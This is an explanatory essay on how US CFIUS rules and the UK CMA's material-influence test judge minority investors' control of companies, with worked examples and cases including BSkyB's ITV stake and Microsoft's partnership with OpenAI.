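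Six common protections for minority shareholders do not in themselves give control. An investor may have the power to stop a company from selling or pledging all or substantially all of its assets, voluntarily filing for bankruptcy, contracting with its majority investors, or guaranteeing their debts. The investor may also have the power to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage, to block changes to the rights attached to its own class of shares, and to block amendments to the founding documents on any of these subjects.

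CFIUS's regulations list minority shareholder protections that do not by themselves confer control. These rights mostly stop the majority from taking the minority's money, and they give the investor little power to steer the business. The list includes a veto over the sale of the whole company, but not a veto over the sale of one principal asset, such as the main factory. CFIUS decides case by case whether protections outside the list confer control.

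The regulation applies the definition to eight invented companies. The table gives the results, all of which assume that no other facts matter.

| Foreign investor's position | Control? |
|---|---|
| 7 percent of the votes and the right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent, one of seven board seats, and only the listed protections | No |
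| 20 percent, an irrevocable agreement that rules out control, and two of the listed protections | No |
| Five investors with 10 percent each who financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block | Yes, together |
| The same five investors with no arrangement to act together | No |
| General partner with 2 percent of a partnership and sole authority over important matters | Yes |
| Limited partner with 49 percent, a veto over major investments, and the choice of the fund's representatives on company boards | Yes, alongside the general partner |

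Control depends on the investor's rights. The size of a holding is a poor guide, since the shareholder with 7 percent has control and the one with 20 percent does not.

The 9 percent example shows that CFIUS can treat vetoes as control without the extra circumstances that the Delaware court relied on in Basho. But the investor in the example holds a veto over dismissing executives together with other vetoes, so the example doesn't show whether that veto alone would be enough.

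### Promises, later changes and passive holdings

Investors sometimes promise not to use their power. *§ 800.301*, on the website CustomsMobile, reproduces the companion rules on which deals CFIUS may review. In one example, a foreign company buys half of an American business and agrees not to use its votes or other rights for ten years. CFIUS may still review the purchase as one that could give control. The investor with 20 percent in the table avoids this treatment because its promise is irrevocable and rules out control completely. The regulation doesn't explain the difference, but the obvious reason is that a ten-year promise expires.

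An investor can also come under review without buying another share. Suppose a foreign company has owned 10 percent of an American business for years without controlling it. If the business then grants it the right to appoint the chief executive and chief technical officer, CFIUS can review the change in rights as a transaction. CFIUS can also review a purchase by an American who secretly uses a foreign company's money to evade review, much as the residents of Conroe held bank shares for Mexican investors.

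Holdings of 10 percent or less fall outside the control test if the investor holds them "solely for the purpose of passive investment". To meet this condition, the investor must not intend to exercise control, must have no rights that would amount to control, and must do nothing inconsistent with being passive. A foreign company that buys 7 percent on the open market and does nothing else qualifies for this exception. One that buys 5 percent and receives one of eleven board seats does not, and CFIUS would have to look at the rest of its rights to decide whether it has control.

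Business dependence counts for much less under CFIUS's control test than under the Federal Reserve's rule. In one example, a foreign company contracts to buy the entire annual production of a manufacturer of armoured personnel carriers. The contract would give the company great influence over the manufacturer, but the contract alone does not give CFIUS jurisdiction under the control test, and neither does a licence to use the manufacturer's technology. Similarly, a foreign bank's loan to an American company does not come under review merely because it forbids the company to sell its main assets, but a loan that lets the bank appoint most of the board gives the bank control.

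### Which businesses are sensitive

Under the control test, CFIUS could not review a foreign investor's small stake in a company with military technology, even if the investor could use the stake to learn how the technology worked, because the stake did not give control of the company. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended CFIUS's authority to such investments. The main regulations, which took effect in February 2020, use the term "covered investment" for a non-controlling foreign investment that CFIUS may review because of the access or rights it gives.

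The second test applies only to what the regulations call TID businesses, short for technology, infrastructure and data, while the control test can apply to any American business, including a restaurant chain.

The technology category covers companies that make, design, develop or test critical technologies. The definition in eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes military items on the US Munitions List, many civilian products under export controls, nuclear equipment, dangerous biological agents, and emerging technologies under export control. A company that stopped making such a product six months ago still counts if it keeps the equipment and the know-how.

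For infrastructure, the regulations list specific systems and the kinds of work on them that make a company sensitive. One example reproduced by CustomsMobile is a crude oil depot that can hold 50 million barrels. The companies that operate the depot, guard its gate and run its cyber defences all count as sensitive, but the company that made its fence and the one that sold it off-the-shelf security software do not. A supplier of standard software can therefore fall outside the test even if the depot depends on that software.

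The data category includes health, location, biometric and some financial data, when a company can link them to individuals. A company normally qualifies if it has held such data on more than a million people at any point in the past year, or has a business plan to do so. The one-million threshold does not apply to companies that tailor their products to national security agencies or their staff, or to identifiable genetic test results.

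Some commenters wanted the data threshold raised to, for example, five million American citizens. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) kept it at one million people, on the grounds that this would cover the large data collectors but exclude many small businesses. It counted people of any nationality because most companies cannot tell which of their users are citizens.

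### Access, a seat or a say

A foreign investment in a TID business is a covered investment if it gives the investor any one of the following:

- access to material nonpublic technical information
- a seat on the board, the right to observe its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, listed infrastructure or sensitive personal data

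The first trigger is access to technical knowledge that the public doesn't have. The knowledge must reveal how listed infrastructure is designed, located or operated, or be necessary for developing or making a critical technology. Figures on a company's financial performance do not count. In one example, a foreign company gains such access when it buys 4 percent of the business that services a pipeline's control system, on terms that let it see the system's source code. In another, a fund with 5 percent of a company does not have such access because it learns only that the company has finished a prototype, without any technical details.

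CFIUS can review a covered investment "irrespective of the percentage of voting interest acquired". The Treasury Department refused commenters' requests to exempt small deals or small companies, saying that CFIUS would consider the size of the investment in each case.

Access to sensitive technical information is enough to trigger a review because it can lead to harm without any decision by the company. An investor who has read the source code of a pipeline's control system can look for ways to sabotage the pipeline, or pass the code to a government that will, without attending a meeting or influencing the company's decisions. A larger stake would not make the code more useful to a saboteur. The access trigger therefore reflects exposure to a leak, not influence over the company, and should be used cautiously as a measure of influence.

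Commenters also asked whether potential access should count. The Treasury Department answered that CFIUS has jurisdiction once the investor has been given access, regardless of whether or when the investor uses it. This avoids the need to prove whether someone has read a file, which can be hard, especially if they haven't.

The second trigger also sets a much lower bar than the Federal Reserve's rule, because even a nonvoting observer seat is enough. The lower bar makes sense if the concern is what the observer hears. An observer may also influence the directors, but the rule applies either way.

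Only the third trigger is directly about influence, and it is broad. Involvement means "the right or ability to participate, whether or not exercised". It includes holding a veto, sitting on a committee that makes decisions, giving input into a final decision, advising whoever makes it, and advising on the choice of officers. The decisions must be substantive rather than strictly administrative, and include those on pricing, supply, research budgets, cyber security and who may see sensitive data.

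An investor with 4 percent of a company has a covered investment if the company must consult it about licensing a critical technology, even if the company is free to ignore the advice. An investor with 4 percent of a strategic port terminal also has a covered investment if it can approve or reject the terminal's customers. If it can decide only whether to claim certain tax credits connected with the terminal, that right does not make its investment covered.

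There is no minimum stake, but the investor normally needs some equity or an instrument that can convert into equity. The exception is a loan with the features of equity. For example, a foreign bank that lends to a TID business and receives dividends and one of fifteen board seats has a covered investment, even though it owns no shares. A consultant who studies the business's source code for a fee has made no investment. Other laws, mainly export controls, cover technology transferred without an investment.

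These distinctions matter for the supplier that owns 3 percent of its customer and hears from the customer's managers before every big decision. Suppose the supplier is foreign and the customer makes an export-controlled product. The supplier's advice to the managers fits the definition of involvement, but the investment must be what "affords" that involvement. The managers probably call because they need the component, and they might call just as often if the supplier owned no shares. If the share purchase came with a promise to consult the supplier, the investment would clearly afford the involvement. Without such a promise, CFIUS would have to determine why the managers call, and the regulation gives little guidance on how to do that.

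### Exceptions for allies and passive fund partners

FIRRMA required the regulations to limit the new test to certain categories of foreign investors. The Treasury therefore excepted investors with close ties to selected allies, initially Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. An excepted investor can hold 4 percent of a TID business and observe its board meetings without making a covered investment. The exception does not apply to the control test, so CFIUS can still review the same investor's purchase of the whole company.

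Another exception covers investment funds. Many American funds raise money from foreign pension funds, governments and wealthy families. These investors usually become limited partners, who provide money while a general partner runs the fund. A limited partner may sit on an advisory committee, and without the exception that role could look like involvement in the companies the fund owns.

Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner's seat on a fund's advisory committee does not create a covered investment if several conditions hold. The general partner must manage the fund exclusively and must not be foreign. The committee must have no power over the fund's investment decisions or over the general partner's decisions about the companies the fund invests in. The foreign partner must not otherwise be able to control the fund and must not receive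 material technical information through the committee. The investment also must not give the foreign partner any of the three rights that trigger review.

One condition is that the foreign partner cannot on its own choose the general partner, dismiss it, prevent its dismissal or set its pay. A removal right, meaning the power to dismiss whoever makes the decisions, would give the partner the same kind of indirect influence that a majority shareholder has over a board.

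A fund that fails one of these conditions does not automatically come under review. The Treasury Department said that the exception creates no presumption against such funds, and that whether they come under review would depend on the facts of the investment.

### When filing is compulsory

Filing is voluntary for most covered investments, but in two main cases the parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. They can submit either a declaration or a full notice.

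In the first case, the parties must file because an investor is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold at 25 percent of the votes for the investor's stake in the TID business and 49 percent for the government's stake in the investor. The governments of excepted allies do not count.

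A government's indirect interest is calculated by multiplying the stakes along the chain of ownership. If a foreign government owns 75 percent of a holding company that owns 49 percent of an investor, the government's interest in the investor is 0.75 × 0.49, or 36.75 percent, which is below the threshold. If the holding company instead owns 51 percent, the rule makes it the investor's parent and treats its stake as 100 percent, so the government's interest becomes 75 percent. The additional 2 percentage points roughly double the government's calculated interest, although they may change little in practice.

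The second case concerns critical technology, where even a tiny stake can require a filing. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires one if the American company would need government authorisation to export its technology to the investor. The same test applies to the investor's own large shareholders. In one example, a foreign company buys an American manufacturer whose product needs no licence for export to the buyer's home country. The parties must still file because a citizen of another country owns 25 percent of the buyer, and exports to that country do need a licence.

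This rule, set out in a September 2020 amendment published on govinfo, replaced one based on industry codes. The test became whether the company would need export authorisation to send the technology to the investor or to certain foreign owners behind it. The change made sense because export controls are meant to determine who should not have a technology, and industry codes give little information about that.

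There are exceptions here too, including for funds with American managers and passive foreign partners. But a limited partner that receives technical information may have to file for itself even when the fund does not.

### Cerebras, Rain AI and U.S. Steel

The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that anyone has filed. The public therefore learns about particular cases mainly from the companies and the press, and often doesn't learn the terms that decided them.

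Cerebras, a Californian designer of AI chips, disclosed a CFIUS case in 2024 when it applied to sell shares to the public. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was a small shareholder and accounted for 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of that year. G42 had agreed to buy a further $335 million of shares. The companies notified CFIUS, then changed the agreement so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

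Giving up votes removes one route to control, but a holder of non-voting shares can still have a covered investment if it sees chip designs or observes board meetings. G42's importance as a customer does not trigger either test, although its business with the company was far above the highest business limit in the Federal Reserve's table. Once CFIUS had jurisdiction, it could still consider that importance when judging the risk.

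In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a Californian start-up working on chips modelled on the brain. According to press reports in late 2023, the US government made the fund sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The case shows that CFIUS can undo a minority investment in a small company. The reports did not establish whether the fund had a board seat or access to designs, so the case can't show which right was decisive.

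The American government acquired vetoes over some decisions at U.S. Steel. In January 2025, President Biden prohibited Japan's Nippon Steel from buying the company. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase in June, with conditions. Nippon Steel got all the ordinary shares, and the government got a single special share, often called a golden share, that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, moving production abroad or, for set periods, closing plants. The CFIUS report for 2025 mentions one agreement that followed a new review of a deal prohibited earlier that year. It doesn't name the companies, but the description fits U.S. Steel.

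CFIUS's definition of control is a good way to judge what the government gained in U.S. Steel. It lists a special share as one means of control, and closing or relocating production facilities as an important matter. If a foreign government held the same share in an American company, CFIUS would very probably find control, as it does for the investor with 9 percent and vetoes. Nippon Steel also has control, since more than one party can control a company under this test. Nippon Steel can decide what U.S. Steel makes and whom it hires, while the government can mostly only refuse what Nippon Steel proposes.

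### Filings in 2025

CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 covered transactions in 2025, 207 filed as notices and 140 as declarations. The number of separate deals was smaller, because parties sometimes withdraw a notice and file it again, or follow a declaration with a notice. The tables sort the filings by industry and country but not by whether the investor would gain control, so they don't show how many were for covered investments. The parties said that 51 of the declarations were mandatory, but that figure includes both investors who would gain control and those who wouldn't.

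CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and could not reach a conclusion in 11. The parties withdrew the other one. Of the 207 notices, 114 went on to an investigation. CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices, including some where the parties had abandoned the deal and the government wanted protection in the meantime.

The conditions CFIUS has imposed show what worries it about foreign investors. Some companies had to limit sharing intellectual property or keep their computer networks separate. Others had to restrict communication with the investor, or get government approval before the investor gained more shares or rights. Such terms can let an investor keep its stake while removing most of the access that brought the deal under review.

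Presidents issued decisions on only nine of the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, but that figure understates CFIUS's power because it omits deals that parties abandon after CFIUS objects. In 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices, mostly after CFIUS had told them that their deal posed a risk. They filed again in 51 of those cases and abandoned the deal in the other ten. Three of the ten deals failed for commercial reasons. The other seven ended after CFIUS either found no conditions that would adequately address the risk or proposed conditions that the parties rejected.

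### The complaint that CFIUS is opaque

Critics of the 2020 regulations said that CFIUS's authority was too broad and its use too hard to predict. Some said the threshold for control was too low and discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury Department replied that FIRRMA had kept CFIUS's authority over any deal that could lead to foreign control, and that changing a well-established definition amid so many other changes would make deals less certain. This is a reasonable argument against changing the definition at that time, but it doesn't show that the threshold is right.

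Other commenters wanted more guidance on how reviews would be decided. One noted that the regulations never define national security. Others asked for a list of factors that would let parties obtain clearance within 30 days. The Treasury referred to the factors in the statute and to guidance from 2008, and said that assessments depended too heavily on the facts of each case for a checklist. A checklist would also help a hostile investor design a deal to pass review.

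The complaint is much more justified about how CFIUS judges risk than about which deals it may review. The rules on jurisdiction come with dozens of worked examples, and a lawyer can usually say whether a board observer's seat makes a deal reviewable. It is much harder to predict whether CFIUS will then clear the deal, attach conditions or push the investor out. Confidentiality adds to the difficulty, because CFIUS publishes totals and a long list of general concerns rather than the reasons for its decisions. Delaware's judges do publish their reasons, so investors can study earlier outcomes and critics can point to inconsistencies. Companies have good reason to want their CFIUS filings kept secret, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether CFIUS treats similar investors alike.

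Frequent filers also wanted CFIUS to give them credit for their record. Commenters proposed a "trusted investor" category for investors without close ties to an excepted ally, and faster reviews or letters of comfort for investors CFIUS had already cleared. The Treasury rejected all these proposals in 2020. It said that the short declaration was already a fast process, and that a good record was a poor basis for exempting an investor from CFIUS's jurisdiction altogether.

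In 2025 the Treasury launched the Known Investor Pilot Program, which collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that an official expected the fast-track programme to start in 2027. It should save time for frequent investors, because CFIUS will already know who owns them and how they are run. Investors still won't learn from it how CFIUS weighs the risks of a particular deal, and a known investor who takes a 4 percent stake in a chip designer and a board observer seat could still have to file.

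## The UK's material influence test and the Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry

British merger law recognises three levels of control, whereas under the American tests for banks and foreign takeovers an investor either has control or lacks it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, therefore sometimes has to judge how much control a company has gained. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but did not control it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, had long been its only supplier of computing power and held a licence to its technology, but had no seat on its board.

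### Three levels of control

British law treats two businesses as merging when they come under common ownership or control. The Enterprise Act 2002 distinguishes three levels:

- material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy materially
- de facto control, the ability in practice to determine that policy without a majority of the votes
- a controlling interest, which normally means more than half of the votes

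When a company moves to a higher level of control over another, UK law can treat the change as a new merger, even if the company has bought no more shares.

"Policy" here means how a business behaves in its markets. The CMA's current guidance mentions commercial objectives, the budget, business plans, major investments and the appointment of senior managers. An acquirer can have material influence without any say in daily operations. The CMA does not have to show that the acquirer has used its influence, because being able to use it is enough.

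Material influence is influence in the ordinary sense. UK law treats it as a form of control because a company can harm competition without running its rival. For example, an airline can weaken a competitor by stopping it from raising money for new planes, even if it can't choose the competitor's routes. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) points out that many other merger laws start at the higher threshold of "decisive influence".

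Control alone does not give the CMA jurisdiction. The target must also have UK turnover above £100 million, or the two businesses must together supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK, or they must meet a third test aimed at very large companies. The CMA normally has four months from the time a merger takes place or becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, and this deadline greatly affected the OpenAI case.

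### Shares, board seats and dependence

Under the CMA's guidance, material influence comes mainly from shareholdings, rights to appoint directors or board observers, and agreements that make the target dependent on the acquirer. One of these can be enough, but the CMA usually relies on several together. A minority shareholder with only normal investor protections is unlikely to have material influence.

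A shareholder with more than 25 percent of the votes in a British company generally has material influence, because it can block special resolutions. These need three-quarters of the votes cast and cover decisions such as changes to the company's constitution. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) notes that a stake of 15 percent can also confer material influence, as can a smaller one in exceptional cases.

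Under the guidance, exclusivity, close relations and economic dependence amount to material influence only if they let the acquirer influence the target's strategic decisions. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, uses fixed percentages of revenue or expenses. The British approach addresses the complaint that using those percentages means treating influence over a contract as influence over management, but it requires the CMA to have evidence from inside the companies.

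The supplier that owns 3 percent of its customer is probably more likely to meet the UK test than either American test. The customer's managers defer to it on new products and possible buyers. Both are matters of commercial policy, so the CMA could well find material influence. De facto control would be harder to establish, because the supplier only turns down plans that the managers bring to it.

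### How 17.9 percent of ITV became a veto

In 2006 the satellite broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9 percent of ITV, Britain's largest commercial television company. If every shareholder voted, BSkyB would have fallen well short of the 25 percent it needed to block a special resolution. But many shareholders don't vote, and every absent vote makes the remaining ones count for more. BSkyB's share of the votes cast was 17.9 percent divided by the turnout:

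| Turnout | BSkyB's share of votes cast | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.8% | Yes |
| 65% | 27.5% | Yes |
| 70% | 25.6% | Yes |
| 75% | 23.9% | No |
| 80% | 22.4% | No |

The veto disappears once turnout reaches 71.6 percent. At 70 percent turnout, a holder needs 35 percent of all the shares to pass an ordinary resolution alone but only 17.5 percent to block a special one.

The CMA's two predecessors handled the case. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT) looked at attendance and voting at ITV's recent meetings and concluded in *Acquisition by British Sky Broadcasting Group plc* that BSkyB was likely to have more than 25 percent of the votes cast. It also took into account that BSkyB might obtain a board seat. The Competition Commission then investigated in depth. According to a lawyer interviewed by Out-Law News, the Commission considered ITV's likely need to raise capital as well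 as past voting. That need made the veto important, because a British company may need a special resolution to sell new shares to outside investors. Georgetown's veto over share issues at Basho mattered for a similar reason.

BSkyB challenged the finding as irrational. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2008) could review it only as a court reviews a government decision, without deciding afresh whether it was right. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the tribunal held the Commission was entitled to its view on the veto. The Court of Appeal agreed. The court also accepted the authorities' refusal of BSkyB's offer to put its shares in a non-voting trust. The government ordered BSkyB to cut its stake to 7.5 percent, according to The Independent. With that stake, BSkyB could block a special resolution alone only if turnout fell below 30 percent.

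The lawyer in Out-Law News called the case a clear precedent, meaning that later investors with 17.9 percent would have to explain why they did not have material influence. That is a fair warning to investors, but the result depended on ITV's turnout. The same stake would not have carried a veto at a company with 85 percent turnout.

Ryanair's stake in Aer Lingus showed that a shareholder can have material influence over a company whose board opposes it. Aer Lingus had fought off Ryanair's takeover bids, but in 2013 the Competition Commission found that Ryanair's 29.8 percent stake gave it material influence. The Commission worried most that the stake would keep Aer Lingus from combining with another airline, and it ordered Ryanair to cut its holding to 5 percent.

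### What Microsoft had in OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which set up a for-profit company in 2019 and kept control of it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the partnership, with many passages removed at the companies' request. The 2021 figure was removed, but the CMA gives a total of $13 billion for the three investments, so the 2021 investment was about $2 billion. Microsoft invested a further undisclosed sum in October 2024.

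Microsoft got few formal powers for its investment. Its voting rights covered only the usual protections for financial investors, and OpenAI's non-profit ran the company through a subsidiary. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right.

Microsoft's commercial rights were much stronger. OpenAI had to buy its computing power from Microsoft and host its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft would also build a series of supercomputers for OpenAI as part of this arrangement. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and exclusive rights to some technology, including anything relating to artificial general intelligence. Each company received a share of the other's revenue from the technology.

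During the inquiry, Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. This admission carried little risk for Microsoft because the CMA's deadline for reviewing that influence had passed years earlier. The CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

### November 2023

At the start of November 2023 the non-profit's board had three independent members and three who held senior posts at OpenAI, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17 the board dismissed Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research laboratory. On November 20 a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. The next morning Microsoft said publicly that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI's management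 announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but had apparently helped to reverse the board's most important decision within four days. On December 8, the CMA opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had gained the power to determine OpenAI's policy. It worried that Microsoft might use such power to keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software companies.

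After examining internal documents, the CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it publicly. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board during the crisis and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people. It heard about the proposed new board through Altman, and the CMA found that its role in choosing the members was not decisive.

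The CMA did accept that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but this does not mean that Microsoft had control. If his return required both Microsoft's job offers and the staff's threat to leave, then Microsoft, like the staff, could have prevented it but could not have brought it about alone. Such power resembles a veto, which British law normally treats as material influence.

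The weak point in this reasoning is that the two pressures were connected. A threat of mass resignation worries a board more when the staff have jobs to go to, and the staff's petition said they could go to Microsoft. The CMA listed the staff and the executives as separate contributors to the outcome, but in its published reasoning it didn't estimate how many people would have threatened to leave without a job waiting. The dismissal itself is better evidence against control. If Microsoft had been able to determine OpenAI's policy, the board could hardly have removed the chief executive without consulting it.

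### Money and governance

The CMA grouped the rest of its evidence under three headings, beginning with investment and corporate governance. It reasoned that an investor with no formal rights may still be able to influence or control a company's policy if the company depends on it heavily enough. OpenAI needed very large sums for computing and staff, and Microsoft was its largest funder.

Internal documents showed regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior managers, and instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. One document dated from before the companies signed the 2023 agreements, and another was a strategy paper that senior Microsoft managers prepared in August 2023. The CMA redacted the details of both but said they were consistent with a high degree of influence.

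One of Microsoft's rights, which the CMA doesn't name but classes as a protection for financial investors, seems to have been more useful than that description suggests. Such a protection can matter little in ordinary times but become valuable when a company needs consent to change its structure. OpenAI said that Microsoft had an incentive to use the right as leverage over OpenAI's planned restructuring, and the CMA thought that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

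There was also evidence that Microsoft's influence was limited. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, and most were independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and it obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. The CMA concluded that OpenAI now depended less on Microsoft's money.

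### Computing power

An AI developer cannot train or run large models without many specialised chips linked together in data centres. The CMA reasoned that a company supplying these chips could gain material influence over the developer, or even control, especially if it is the only supplier. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly.

The CMA found that this gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". The pressure went well beyond the price of computing. An action by Microsoft, which the CMA has redacted, affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. This meets the guidance's requirement that dependence give the supplier influence over its customer's strategy. A company that controls a scarce input can affect what its customer sells and to whom without owning any of the customer's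 shares.

The arrangement changed while the CMA was investigating. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would have only a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft couldn't meet a request. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to invest $100 billion initially.

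Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The CMA noted this and other limits, but decided that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft overall. It concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI after the change.

The CMA looked at whether OpenAI had alternatives to Microsoft, whether Microsoft understood the leverage that a lack of alternatives gave it, and whether this pressure affected OpenAI's commercial choices. It did not calculate the share of OpenAI's spending that went to Microsoft and compare it with a threshold. The answers to the CMA's questions are better evidence of leverage than the size of a bill, but they are much harder to get without powers to demand documents.

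### Licences and consent

The third heading covered intellectual property and the right to commercialise it. Both companies at first gave the CMA one account of certain consent provisions in their agreement. The CMA found numerous instances in their internal documents that did not seem to fit that account, and OpenAI later supplied more evidence. The account itself is redacted, but the published text gives some examples of how the provisions worked.

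In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the other company appears to have built its own product through OpenAI's API, which was open to any customer. In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something else, the details of which the CMA has redacted.

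Apple wanted to build ChatGPT features into its devices, and OpenAI eventually made a deal with it. Microsoft cited the deal as proof of OpenAI's independence. But the CMA wrote that Microsoft "seems to have been content" for OpenAI to proceed. The deal is therefore weaker evidence than Microsoft suggested, because it doesn't show what would have happened if Microsoft had objected.

Microsoft's other examples included ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI announced in August 2023 and aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024 OpenAI also announced features connecting ChatGPT to Microsoft's OneDrive and to its competitor, Google Drive.

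### Why the CMA stopped short of control

The CMA concluded that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, and that this amounted to "a high degree of material influence". It did not find that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests on computing supply, finding new investors and deals with other companies.

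This finding is firmer than it may appear because the legal standard for an in-depth investigation is low. The CMA needed only to believe that Microsoft might have gained control and that competition might suffer. After reading the documents, it did not believe that Microsoft might have gained control.

The most useful part of the decision is the CMA's method of comparing the contracts with what people at both companies wrote and did. From the contracts alone, Microsoft would have seemed to have little influence over OpenAI's governance and a great deal over its supply of computing power. The CMA learned from other documents how often the two companies talked, what pressure Microsoft considered or applied, and when OpenAI held back.

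The companies' own statements were less reliable. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. By then OpenAI was planning its restructuring and seeking new computing arrangements, so it probably had more reason to draw attention to Microsoft's power. Patagonia's witnesses raised the same difficulty in the 1970s.

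Acts of independence are good evidence against control, but they vary in strength. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* concludes that companies in this position should be able to point to decisions that did not suit the investor. A company could easily collect examples that matter little to the investor, though. Adding a Google Drive button probably did Microsoft little harm, and an investor in full control might have allowed it. The new computing arrangements are stronger evidence because they reduced Microsoft's leverage, although OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to get them.

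Such evidence can also miss cases where managers change or drop plans because they expect an objection. The unnamed project that OpenAI decided not to pursue in 2024 could be an example, or OpenAI could have dropped it for ordinary business reasons.

The CMA assessed whether Microsoft had control of OpenAI as of March 2025, relying particularly on the changes made that January. It found that Microsoft did not, and inferred that no change of control had taken place. This doesn't strictly follow, because Microsoft could have gained control in 2023 and lost it later. The CMA had a practical reason to focus on the present, since its task was to decide whether the partnership in its current form needed a review. But the decision leaves open how the CMA would have judged the partnership when OpenAI depended on Microsoft most.

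### What the redactions hide

Readers can follow the structure of the CMA's reasoning, but redactions often prevent them from checking how much weight a piece of evidence deserved. The CMA redacted the five critical inputs, the options in Microsoft's strategy paper, most of the ways Microsoft used computing to put pressure on OpenAI, and the importance of the API business that remained exclusive. It also redacted part of its conclusion on intellectual property, so readers can see that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's ability to do something, but not what that was.

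The deletions affect the central judgement. If one deleted passage described Microsoft delaying a major product for months, the case for de facto control would look stronger than if it described Microsoft merely complaining about a press release. The published decision is consistent with either. The CMA had to protect commercial secrets, and it released far more of its reasoning than CFIUS does, but outsiders still have to largely trust its conclusion that Microsoft's influence, though high, fell short of control.

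### Delay, deadlines and political pressure

The inquiry ran for nearly fifteen months, from December 8, 2023, to March 5, 2025, and ended with a finding that the CMA had no power to review the partnership. Macfarlanes said the CMA's first announcement did not make clear why a question of jurisdiction had taken so long. In its full decision, the CMA cited the large volume of internal documents it had to examine and the continuing changes to the partnership. The CMA formally opened the merger inquiry on March 4, after completing its investigation, so the formal inquiry lasted one day.

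Macfarlanes also suggests that some of the changes to the partnership may have been a response to the investigation. If so, the delay may have done some good by encouraging Microsoft to reduce its influence over OpenAI, but the investigation would also have changed the relationship the CMA was trying to assess. OpenAI's growing need for computing power would explain the January changes equally well.

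A more serious criticism is that the CMA did not investigate in 2019, when it believed Microsoft had gained material influence, and could no longer do so later. The CMA replies that AI was at a much earlier stage then and that OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought that Microsoft probably already had material influence and that the agreement had not changed this.

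Both decisions are defensible, but together they show a gap in the law. Material influence covers everything from a modest say in a company's decisions to a power just short of control. Microsoft's investment rose from $1 billion to more than $13 billion, and a partnership that was too small to worry about in 2019 had become important by 2023. Microsoft's influence stayed within that one level, so the increase did not count as a new merger. Parliament could let the CMA review large increases within a level, but any major new contract between partners might then count as a merger.

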